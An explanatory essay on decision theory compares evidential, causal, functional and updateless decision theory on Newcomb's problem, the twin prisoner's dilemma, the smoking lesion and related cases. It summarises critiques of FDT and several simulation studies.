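# Functional and Updateless Decision Theory for Copies and Predictors, Compared with Averaging Rules

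## Decisions that are copied or predicted

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. In the usual textbook case, the outcome also depends on the weather, a coin or a market, none of which is affected by how she reasons. The problem is harder when someone has predicted her decision before she makes it, or when another person or machine is working through the same decision in the same way and will reach the same answer. Her choice is then evidence about a part of the world that it does not cause. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over whether such evidence should count in favour of an act, and much of the argument has been about two puzzles.

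### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she came in, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in B if it forecast one-boxing and left B empty if it forecast two-boxing. The contents can no longer change. She knows all of this, including that the predictor is usually right.

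| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, shows how an ordinary predictor could do well enough by sorting people into categories. This addresses the objection that nobody will ever face the puzzle, which arises because the predictor is often described as a god or a visiting alien. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. A predictor who forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group, and for a random 13.9% of the larger, will be right about 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers. The arithmetic below shows that this is far more accurate than the puzzle requires.

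### Two versions of expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Utility here is assumed to be proportional to dollars. This definition leaves open which probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causal influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, but it has no effect on the next toss.

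Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given that the agent does a:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is over all outcomes, and U(o) is the utility of o. EDT recommends the act with the highest V, which is roughly the act the agent would be happiest to learn she had chosen.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, writes it with an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced:

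C(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

To calculate P(o | do(a)), the agent sets her act to a, traces its effects, and holds fixed everything the act does not cause. CDT has several other formulations, and they agree about Newcomb's problem.

Now let the predictor be right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. EDT gives

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

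One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2R × 1,000,000 is more than 1,001,000, which means R exceeds 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin flip. At R = 0.75, the expected value is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. Her act does not cause the box to be full or empty, so p is the same in both lines:

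C(one box) = p × 1,000,000

C(two boxes) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever p is, and R does not appear at all.

EDT's verdict depends on the R in the formula being the agent's own probability, given everything she knows about herself. This may differ from the predictor's success rate with other people, even if that rate is high. Neal's example is a game-show contestant from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. She is a graduate student in philosophy, the show's oracle has asked her only whether she is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore infer that box B is empty before she decides. Her choice adds nothing to that evidence, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The two theories disagree only when the choice itself provides further evidence about the prediction.

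### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The second puzzle replaces the predictor with another chooser. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. Both know that they reason alike, from the same considerations. Each cares only about her own money.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
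|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The agent's payoffs match the Newcomb table cell for cell. If she is certain that the twins will match, EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000, so it recommends cooperating. CDT holds the twin's choice fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so CDT recommends defecting. Two CDT agents in this position receive $1,000 each.

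The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. On his account, Newcomb's problem requires only that the million depend on some process that could serve to predict the agent's choice and that she cannot influence. The process need not come before her choice, and no one has to think of it as a forecast. The best such process is a replica of her in a replica of her predicament, and the other prisoner is a replica of a sort, though often a poor one.

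Even a poor predictive process is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Lewis let the process be more reliable about one choice than about the other and averaged the two reliabilities. Declining the thousand then has the higher V whenever that average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This threshold is again 0.5005 when r = 0.001, and it would be 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one. The two theories can therefore disagree when two people are only somewhat alike, provided that each takes her own choice as evidence about the other's.

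### Dominance and riches

People have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to solve it. Of those readers, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

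The case for taking both boxes is the dominance argument. When the agent chooses, the million is either in box B or not. If it is, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only B pays $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both pays $1,000 and taking only B pays nothing. Taking both pays $1,000 more in either case, so the argument does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. An agent who follows EDT would go against this advice, even though she knows what it would be. She would even pay to keep the contents hidden, because she would take both boxes if she saw them, and a predictor who foresaw that would have left B empty.

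Dominance reasoning fails when the act influences the state, but a correlation between them is not enough to rule it out. A student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in either case, is using dominance wrongly, because studying changes her chance of passing. One way to exclude her argument is to apply dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which would also exclude Newcomb's problem. Nozick considered that restriction and rejected it because of a case like this one. A man knows that his father is either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who did not. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would enjoy an academic career somewhat more than professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because that choice would be evidence that T is his father. Nozick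 called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's career does not affect who his father is.

Nozick cautioned that whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult may also be a reason to decide them differently. One possible difference is that the man would have the gene however he reasoned about careers, whereas a predictor who models the agent's reasoning gets the answer right because of how the agent reasons. Neal's predictor, who sorts people by background, looks more like the gene in this respect.

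The case for one-boxing is the argument from riches, also known by the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" People who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, and people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. At R = 0.75, their average takings are $750,000 and $251,000. An agent who wants only money and knows these figures can join the richer group by giving up $1,000. CDT's estimate of the payoff looks odd beside this record. An agent who is sure she will two-box should assign a probability of 0.25 to the box being full, so CDT gives one-boxing an expected payoff of $250,000, although three in four one-boxers collect the million. And if she could bind herself before the predictor examined her, CDT would recommend binding herself to one-boxing, because her commitment would then cause the forecast. Some causal theorists accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy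 reports that they can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while holding that the act itself is not rational.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because by the time they chose, the predictor had already reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. The textbook gives an everyday analogy: people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the charge of rewarding irrationality would be fair if the predictor paid people for using a particular method, such as picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. They add that calling the act irrational assumes the point in dispute.

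Lewis had partly conceded that last point. He looked for neutral ground by imagining a predictor who instead leaves the million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. No such predictor is possible, because once the agent believes that making a choice will get her the million, that choice has the higher V and EDT no longer counts it as irrational. One-boxers therefore need not accept that a predictor can openly enrich the irrational, and Lewis called the result a standoff. That seems right as far as these two arguments go. The dominance argument compares two acts with the contents of the box held fixed, and the riches argument compares people whose boxes differ because their choices differ. The arguments differ over which facts an agent should hold fixed while she weighs her options, as Barnett says decision theories do generally.

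### Copies, policies and reference classes

A copy is a person or process that makes the same choice as the agent when given the same input. The perfect twin is one example, and Lewis allowed for many others, such as an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. A predictor may also contain a copy if it makes its forecast by simulating the agent.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Suppose box B is transparent as well, so she sees whether it is full before she chooses. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies. One is to take only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. For some policies, no prediction can be correct. Neal points out that if her policy is to take both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty, the predictor will be wrong either way.

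A reference class is the set of people whose outcomes are counted because, for all the agent knows, she might be any of them. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious if, as functionalists hold, consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Someone standing before the boxes could not then tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one, so her reference class would include both.

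Counting other people's outcomes can change a decision even if nobody else's choice varies with the agent's. Suppose the agent in the twins case cannot tell which twin she is, so she scores each option by the average of what the two receive. Suppose also that the other twin's choice is held fixed, as in CDT. If the other cooperates, cooperating gives an average of $1,000,000 and defecting gives $500,500. If the other defects, cooperating gives $500,500 and defecting gives $1,000. Cooperation now dominates, by $499,500 in each case. EDT also favored cooperation, but it counted only the agent's own money and let the twin's choice vary with hers.

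In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of her decision function, so anything that computes or accurately models that function varies with her choice. In updateless decision theory (UDT), she chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under her prior probabilities, then follows it whatever she observes. Researchers on artificial agents took up these theories because, as Barnett notes, such agents are far more likely than humans to share the world with copies of themselves and with others who can read their source code. Averaging over a reference class starts from the payoffs instead and leaves open which choices are linked. An agent whose decision may be copied or predicted therefore has to determine both whose choices vary with hers and whose outcomes she should count.

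## How functional decision theory chooses an output

In FDT, an agent's model of the world includes her decision function, a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, values and observations as input and returns an action. She uses this model to determine whose choices vary with her own. For each possible action, she works out what would happen if the function returned it, both in her own case and wherever a twin computes the function or a predictor forecasts its output. She then takes the action with the best results.

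The idea came from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which extended causal diagrams to represent the unknown outputs of computations, including the agent's own decision. Causal diagrams use arrows to show what influences what. An agent using the extended diagrams takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with her twin, but she does not give up a harmless pleasure merely because it is a bad sign. FDT kept these diagrams and reaches the same decisions in these cases. Yudkowsky and Soares name the 2010 work as one of several forerunners, and describe their contribution as a single rule that needs no special adjustment for each new problem.

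### Setting the node

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a graph of what depends on what, with a node for the output of the agent's decision function on her present input.
2. Set that node to one of the available actions.
3. Carry the change along the arrows to everything that depends on the node, and leave the rest of the graph alone.
4. Calculate the expected utility of the result.
5. Repeat this for every other action, and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

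Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, x is what she has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. E is the expected value, and argmaxₐ picks the action a that maximizes it. On the left side of the equation, FDT(P, G, x) is the action the agent ends up taking, while on the right it is the name of a node in her graph. The original underlines the inputs on the right to distinguish the two. Her model thus contains a node for the very calculation she is doing, which is harmless because the graph can include a node for the output before she knows its value.

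FDT uses the same do operator as CDT. A CDT agent applies it to the node for her physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to a node one step further back, and her act is one of several things that may change with that node.

### Subjunctive dependence

The arrows leading out of the new node represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. The connection is weaker, but still present, when a calculator is faulty or a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect.

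Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the calculator there displays, her note also depends on the sum. Correlation alone is not enough for dependence. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the Tokyo one would still be pink.

A function has only one output for a given input, so if the agent's function returns "cooperate", a world in which it returns "defect" is as impossible as one in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The agent still has to consider that world to compare her options, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no general account of how to reason from a logical impossibility. They considered trying to avoid this problem by having the agent imagine that she has a different decision function. But the predictor has modelled her actual function, so she would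 still need to imagine that function behaving differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the graph an input to the theory, as CDT does with its causal graph. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from data, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for the non-causal arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The formula gives a definite answer only once people agree on the graph. People can mostly agree on it in the standard puzzles, because it is given that the twins reason alike or that the predictor has studied the agent.

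### The twins and the boxes

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from the function node to the agent's act and to her twin's. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and gets her $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and gets her $1,000, so she cooperates. EDT assigns the same values, but she calculates them by following arrows out of the node, and she would ignore a correlation that didn't result from such arrows. If an opponent's choice does not depend on her function, she holds that choice fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would.

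FDT can recommend cooperating even when the twins are not perfect copies. Suppose that the other player runs the agent's function with probability q and otherwise acts independently of it. Changing the node from "defect" to "cooperate" gains the agent an expected q × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so FDT recommends cooperating whenever q is more than one in a thousand. If the other player tosses a fair coin when acting independently, the two choices must match more than 50.05% of the time, which is the same threshold as for EDT. Because the threshold is so low, FDT's recommendation depends heavily on when two processes count as computing the same function.

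Newcomb's problem has the same shape. One arrow runs from the function to the agent's act, and another runs to the prediction and from there to box B. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the two settings give:

F(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

F(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent who has followed this reasoning is almost certain that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. She still leaves the extra $1,000, because to evaluate taking both boxes she has to set the node to "two boxes", and this changes the prediction too, however confident she was a moment earlier. She holds that her act can differ only if the output of her function differs, and that the predictor's forecast follows that output. She does not believe that a signal travels back in time.

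Whether FDT recommends one-boxing depends on how the predictor works, not just on how accurate it is. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the forecast does not depend on her decision function. She would do the same with Neal's predictor, who sorts people into groups by background.

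FDT also changes what the dominance argument can prove. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the argument already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives, and that every theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed. Levinstein and Soares challenge CDT's notion with a case in which the dominated option looks clearly right. Death will come for the agent tomorrow and has perfectly predicted where she will be. She can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or climb Olympus. Dying on Olympus is better than dying in either city, because the gods will talk to her afterwards.

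| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent on Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Either city is better than Olympus in every column, so a CDT agent never climbs Olympus, and she dies with nothing. An FDT agent compares only the cells in which she and Death are in the same place. These are worth $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, so she climbs. EDT also recommends climbing, so the case is a problem for CDT but does not help to choose between FDT and EDT.

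### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT recommend different acts when something correlates with the agent's act without depending on her decision function. In the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms devised, smoking is harmless. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

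If smoking is a strong enough sign of the lesion, EDT's expected values match those in Newcomb's problem, with $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent can reuse her Newcomb graph, and she smokes because she gains $1,000 whatever her chance of cancer. An FDT agent needs a new graph. Her Newcomb graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction, because the predictor anticipates how she will decide. The lesion doesn't depend on how she will decide, so in the new graph only her act depends on the function. In any problem where this is true, FDT gives the same answer as CDT.

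The 2010 theory supplied an argument that the two problems differ. Yudkowsky used a version with chewing gum, in which a gene leads people both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. A CDT agent would gladly commit in advance to taking one box, but she has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because this would not change her genes. Nozick had asked one-boxers for a difference between cases like these, and this is a good candidate. A two-boxer can still reply that the argument concerns an earlier decision, and that by the time of the choice the agent cannot change either the box's contents or her genes.

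The full FDT treatment is more awkward than this sketch because the lesion changes what people like, and an agent's values are among the inputs to her function. There must therefore be two functions, one for people who enjoy smoking and one for people who do not, and the agent cannot tell which she is running. If p is her probability of having the lesion, setting the smokers' function to "smoke" adds p × $1,000 to her expected payoff and changes nothing else, so she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop the problem because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires. It is also unfair to EDT, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke and the correlation would vanish.

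Levinstein and Soares also consider a harder related problem, Murder Lesion, which the philosopher James Joyce discussed in 2012. An agent must decide whether to shoot a tyrant. A lesion found in 20% of people steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which is worth −30. Only 10% of the others shoot, and they always hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −16.7.

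A lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns for a given input, so it must affect behaviour in some other way. In one version of the story, some people shoot or hold back automatically, and the lesion changes how many do each. The rest, who make up the same fraction 1 − y of people with and without the lesion, do whatever FDT outputs. The output "shoot" is then worth (1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10), or 2(1 − y). This is positive, so FDT recommends shooting.

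Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. That is a fair answer if they describe the case correctly. Lewis gave a similar defense of two-boxers, saying that they never had a chance at the million. The argument from riches therefore can't support FDT on its own. It applies to Newcomb's problem but not to this case only if the graphs correctly show which correlations pass through the function.

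### What happens to an observation

FDT's 2017 formula does not condition on what the agent has observed, as Yudkowsky and Soares also explain in prose. The same paper's formula for CDT does, taking the expected value given do(Act = a) and Obs = x. In FDT's formula, x appears only in the name of the node the agent sets. An agent who sees something different sets a different node, but her probabilities for the rest of the world stay as they were before she looked.

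One expression in their paper points the other way. It concerns the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see that box B is full, and it includes the extra condition Obs = full. The calculation that follows takes no account of this condition. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one:

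F(one box if full) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

F(two boxes if full) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The last term in each line comes from worlds in which box B is empty. An agent that conditioned on seeing the box full would rule out those worlds, compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and take both boxes. The extra condition is probably a mistake, because the definition, explanation and arithmetic are all consistent without it.

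Levinstein and Soares are less explicit. Their formula is

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

where s is a state of the world and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state. They list observations among the inputs to the agent's algorithm but drop them from the notation, and they never say whether P is her probability distribution before or after she has observed something. Read on its own, the formula would fit either. Their treatment of a case called XOR Blackmail shows which they had in mind.

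The agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter in just two circumstances: if there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or if there are termites and she will not pay. The letter tells her all this, and it has now arrived. EDT recommends paying, because payment would be proof that the house is sound. Levinstein and Soares recommend refusing. They add up all four combinations of letter and termites, including the two in which no letter comes, and they use t, the probability of termites before any letter:

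U(pay) = −1,001,000 × t − 1,000 × (1 − t)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000 × t

The first line subtracts $1,000 even when no letter arrives. Soares gives a tidier version in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) exchange about the paper. In his version, she pays only if the letter comes, so the first line becomes −1,000,000 × t − 1,000 × (1 − t). Refusing is still better unless termites are certain. Soares also says that an agent who reasons this way is not updating on the letter. If she considered, for each output, only the worlds in which the letter had arrived, paying would seem to cost $1,000 and refusing $1,000,000.

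The two papers therefore calculate in the same way, but only the 2017 formula shows this. Both also favor a slightly different theory. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version has the agent choose a whole policy instead of an action for one observation, which as far as they can tell matters only in problems with several agents. Leaving the observation out of the probabilities also exposes FDT to the Bomb case, in which the agent can see that the box FDT recommends will kill her.

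### Populations of agents

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tested whether FDT agents would spread through a population by scoring higher than their rivals. The simulation began with 10,000 players. A third always defected, as CDT agents do in a single prisoner's dilemma, another third always cooperated, and the rest followed FDT. In each generation, the program paired players at random 100 times. Mutual cooperation gave each player 7 points and mutual defection gave each 4, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator got 1. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. After each generation, the program copied 1% of the players, favouring high scorers, removed 1%, favouring low scorers, and gave 0.1% a new type at random.

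With these numbers, an FDT agent cooperates when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defects otherwise. In the first generation this earns an average of 6.8 a round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and FDT agents went on to take over the population. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal's accuracy was 60% or lower, however, FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. Their advantage appeared at about 65%.

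Topper also tried starting with about nine defectors for every FDT agent. FDT still won, which Topper takes as evidence that FDT can invade a CDT population. But FDT agents cooperated with one another only once the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they behaved just like defectors, so random mutation must have caused most of their early growth. Without mutation, the ratio stayed near nine to one.

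In a second simulation, players faced the transparent Newcomb problem one at a time. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT quickly took over even a population made up entirely of CDT agents. With random prizes and accuracies, it quickly took over in three of six runs.

These results show that players do better by cooperating selectively when they can partly detect one another's types. They are weaker evidence about the reasoning behind FDT, because Topper left EDT out and the prisoner's dilemma had no simple player that cooperated whenever the signal showed its own type. Such a player would have made the same choices as an FDT agent at the 90% setting, without using any theory of subjunctive dependence.

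*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) applies FDT to the people who write strategies. In a dictator game, one player decides whether to share a sum equally or take it all, and the recipient has no say. Here each strategy is a written document, and the dictator's decision may depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and judged which choice the dictator's document implied. Glass entered nine strategies, and each played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings; one agreed with Claude on 79 and the other on 78.

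The sum was 60, and Glass assumed that extra money matters less the more a player has. Sharing then lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 units and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Mirror, which shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4.

Glass then used two methods to ask what an altruistic author, who cares about the total welfare of all players, should submit. In the first, each author chooses alone and takes the other entries as given. In the second, the altruists reason as FDT recommends. Because they share the same aim and evidence, each treats their own choice as deciding what all of them submit. Glass assigned all the altruists to one strategy at a time, let the other authors adjust, and compared the resulting total welfare.

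Both methods favoured strategies that share conditionally. Whether the bloc made up 5% or 50% of authors, its best strategy was to refuse to share with takers or with anyone who subsidises them. Mirror did almost as well. Always sharing came eighth out of nine, because selfish authors could exploit it and it gave them no reason to behave better.

Glass concludes that altruism works best when it is conditional, whichever decision theory the authors follow. This agreement between decision theories supports the advice, at least for these nine strategies, but gives no reason to prefer FDT, because authors who chose one by one reached much the same answer. Because the documents are public, an author's document causes other dictators to share or take, so even an author who counts only causal effects has a reason to write a conditional one. Glass also assumes that altruists with the same evidence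 would all submit the same strategy, which the tournament did not test.

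## What makes two processes the same computation

An FDT agent who will take one box must still work out what she would get by taking both, so she has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, that her decision function returns "two boxes". Critics have pointed out that this leaves open what else would be true if a fixed function gave a different output, and which physical processes count as computing that function.

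### What follows from an impossibility

When people plan, they mostly suppose things that could happen. Someone who wonders what she would have done if she had missed her train can imagine a world much like this one in which she reached the platform a minute later. But no similar world makes a false statement of arithmetic true. Mathematicians suppose such falsehoods only to refute them, and they accept whatever they can derive along the way. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that if FDT agents reasoned this way, they could derive anything from the false supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing, including that box B is empty and that it contains $1,000,000.

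An FDT agent therefore has to block most of these inferences and keep a few, such as the one from her function's output to the predictor's forecast. Schwarz doubts that she can do this with ordinary probabilities. She would presumably stay certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that her function does not return "two boxes", while supposing that it does. Her probabilities would then be incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to adapt a theorem of Joyce's to FDT, but that theorem assumes coherent probabilities. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed. If she supposes that FDT gives a different answer in this problem, its answers in other problems may have to change too, and she could end up choosing an act here because a different act would have good results in another problem.

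She can avoid much of this when the predictor runs an exact simulation of her. She then needs only one rule, that a function has the same output wherever it is computed, to conclude that the forecast changes with her choice. But a predictor will usually run something cruder, and she then has to work out what the cruder function would return if hers returned "two boxes", which it does not. Logic alone cannot settle this, because both outputs are already fixed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. That opponent's choice should clearly vary with hers, because its instructions refer to her algorithm. The paper offers no general way to handle an algorithm that merely tends to agree with hers, or one that relies on an imperfect model of her.

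A 2026 blog essay argues that this gap leaves FDT without determinate content, because nothing could settle whether changing one person's algorithm would also change that of a brother or an almost exact copy. An obvious repair is to use conditional probabilities, so that the agent asks how likely the predictor's function is to return "two boxes" given that hers does. The essay argues that this turns FDT into a version of EDT. If a predictor looks only for a gene correlated with two-boxing, learning that her function returns "one box" is still evidence that she lacks the gene, so she would one-box, which FDT is supposed to forbid. Counting only correlations with other algorithms does not help. In a modified smoking lesion case, a program checks for the lesion and then makes its carriers ill, and the agent would again refuse to smoke because of a mere correlation.

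This is a good argument that FDT needs a notion of dependence between algorithms that is not just statistical, and that nobody has supplied a general one. It doesn't show that FDT never gives an answer. The essay makes an exception for exact simulation at one point, but that exception helps only if there is a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm.

### The calculators and the sudden switch

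In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same computation. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill holds that there are only two physical processes here, and that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. The same would be true of an agent and a machine that simulates her, so under FDT she should take one box on one reading of the machine's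 symbols and both boxes on another.

A more permissive account of computation would cause the opposite problem. On most accounts, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be paired with the algorithm's steps in some way, and there are many ways to pair them. Part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm under one pairing, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice of boxes.

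MacAskill also objects that FDT must change its advice abruptly. Suppose some physical condition, like the lesion, both inclines people to one-box and leads to money being in box B. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the money is there because someone inspects people for the condition and fills box B for those who have it. This looks like a prediction, so a follower of FDT will presumably want to one-box. There are also intermediate cases, in which the inspector only partly understands what they are doing, or doesn't understand it at all. At some point a tiny difference in the inspector would have to reverse FDT's advice, and MacAskill finds it implausible that what is rational could depend on such a difference.

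FDT's defenders can reply that FDT two-boxes against anyone who predicts from outward signs such as eye colour. MacAskill answers that predictors normally work this way. A predictor might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or might paint one box green because she knows it is the agent's favourite colour. If FDT two-boxes in all these cases, it gives up most of the cases that made one-boxing attractive, since the appeal of one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked. This is a real problem for anyone who came to FDT through the argument from riches, but less of one for someone who agrees with Nozick that it is absurd to choose a career for what it indicates about one's father, because that person already thought the explanation of a correlation should matter.

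### Supposing something possible

Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by supposing, for each act, that she is the kind of agent who chooses it in the present problem. Which kind of agent she is remains a contingent matter, because some people take one box and others take both, and no theorem is false in a world where she belongs to the other group.

Supposing that the agent had a different disposition works well in Newcomb's problem. If she had been a two-boxer, the predictor would have examined a two-boxer and left the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had resisted a similar move because the predictor modelled the function she actually has. But if she supposes a different disposition from the start, she can also suppose that the predictor found it. The twin prisoner's dilemma is less straightforward. If she had been a different kind of agent, her twin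 would have been different too if he was copied from her, but perhaps not if the two merely grew up to reason alike. FDT treats both choices as outputs of one function in either case.

Supposing something possible can still mislead an agent. For example, she may have learned from long experience that the left-hand path pays better. The most plausible worlds in which she goes right anyway may be strange ones, where she had a different history or the right-hand path pays a fortune. Outcomes in those worlds are a poor guide to what she would actually get by going right, so she still has to decide how much of the actual world to hold fixed in the supposition.

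### Pragmatic FDT

A reply to the 2026 essay, published the same year, gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. Its variant, pragmatic FDT, has the agent look for connections that she can check and use. She follows four steps:

1. Find the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is the baseline.
2. Search for mappings that probably hold between her decision process and processes elsewhere in the world.
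3. For each mapping, find the way of deciding that would do best if the other process followed along. Weight that result by the probability that the mapping holds, and assume that the world otherwise behaves as in the baseline.
4. Adopt the best option found if it beats the baseline, and otherwise do what CDT recommends.

A mapping here is a pair of reversible relabellings, one for inputs and one for outputs. Write f for the agent's function, g for the other process, φ for the relabelling of inputs and ψ for that of outputs. The mapping holds if

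g(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x))

for the inputs x that matter. For the two calculators, φ leaves the keys as they are and ψ adds or removes a minus sign. The mapping holds whatever the foreign sign "really" means, so the agent does not have to interpret it. The mapping needs to cover only the part of the behaviour that affects the decision. Two thermostats that switch on below the same temperature match in that respect, even if they share no parts.

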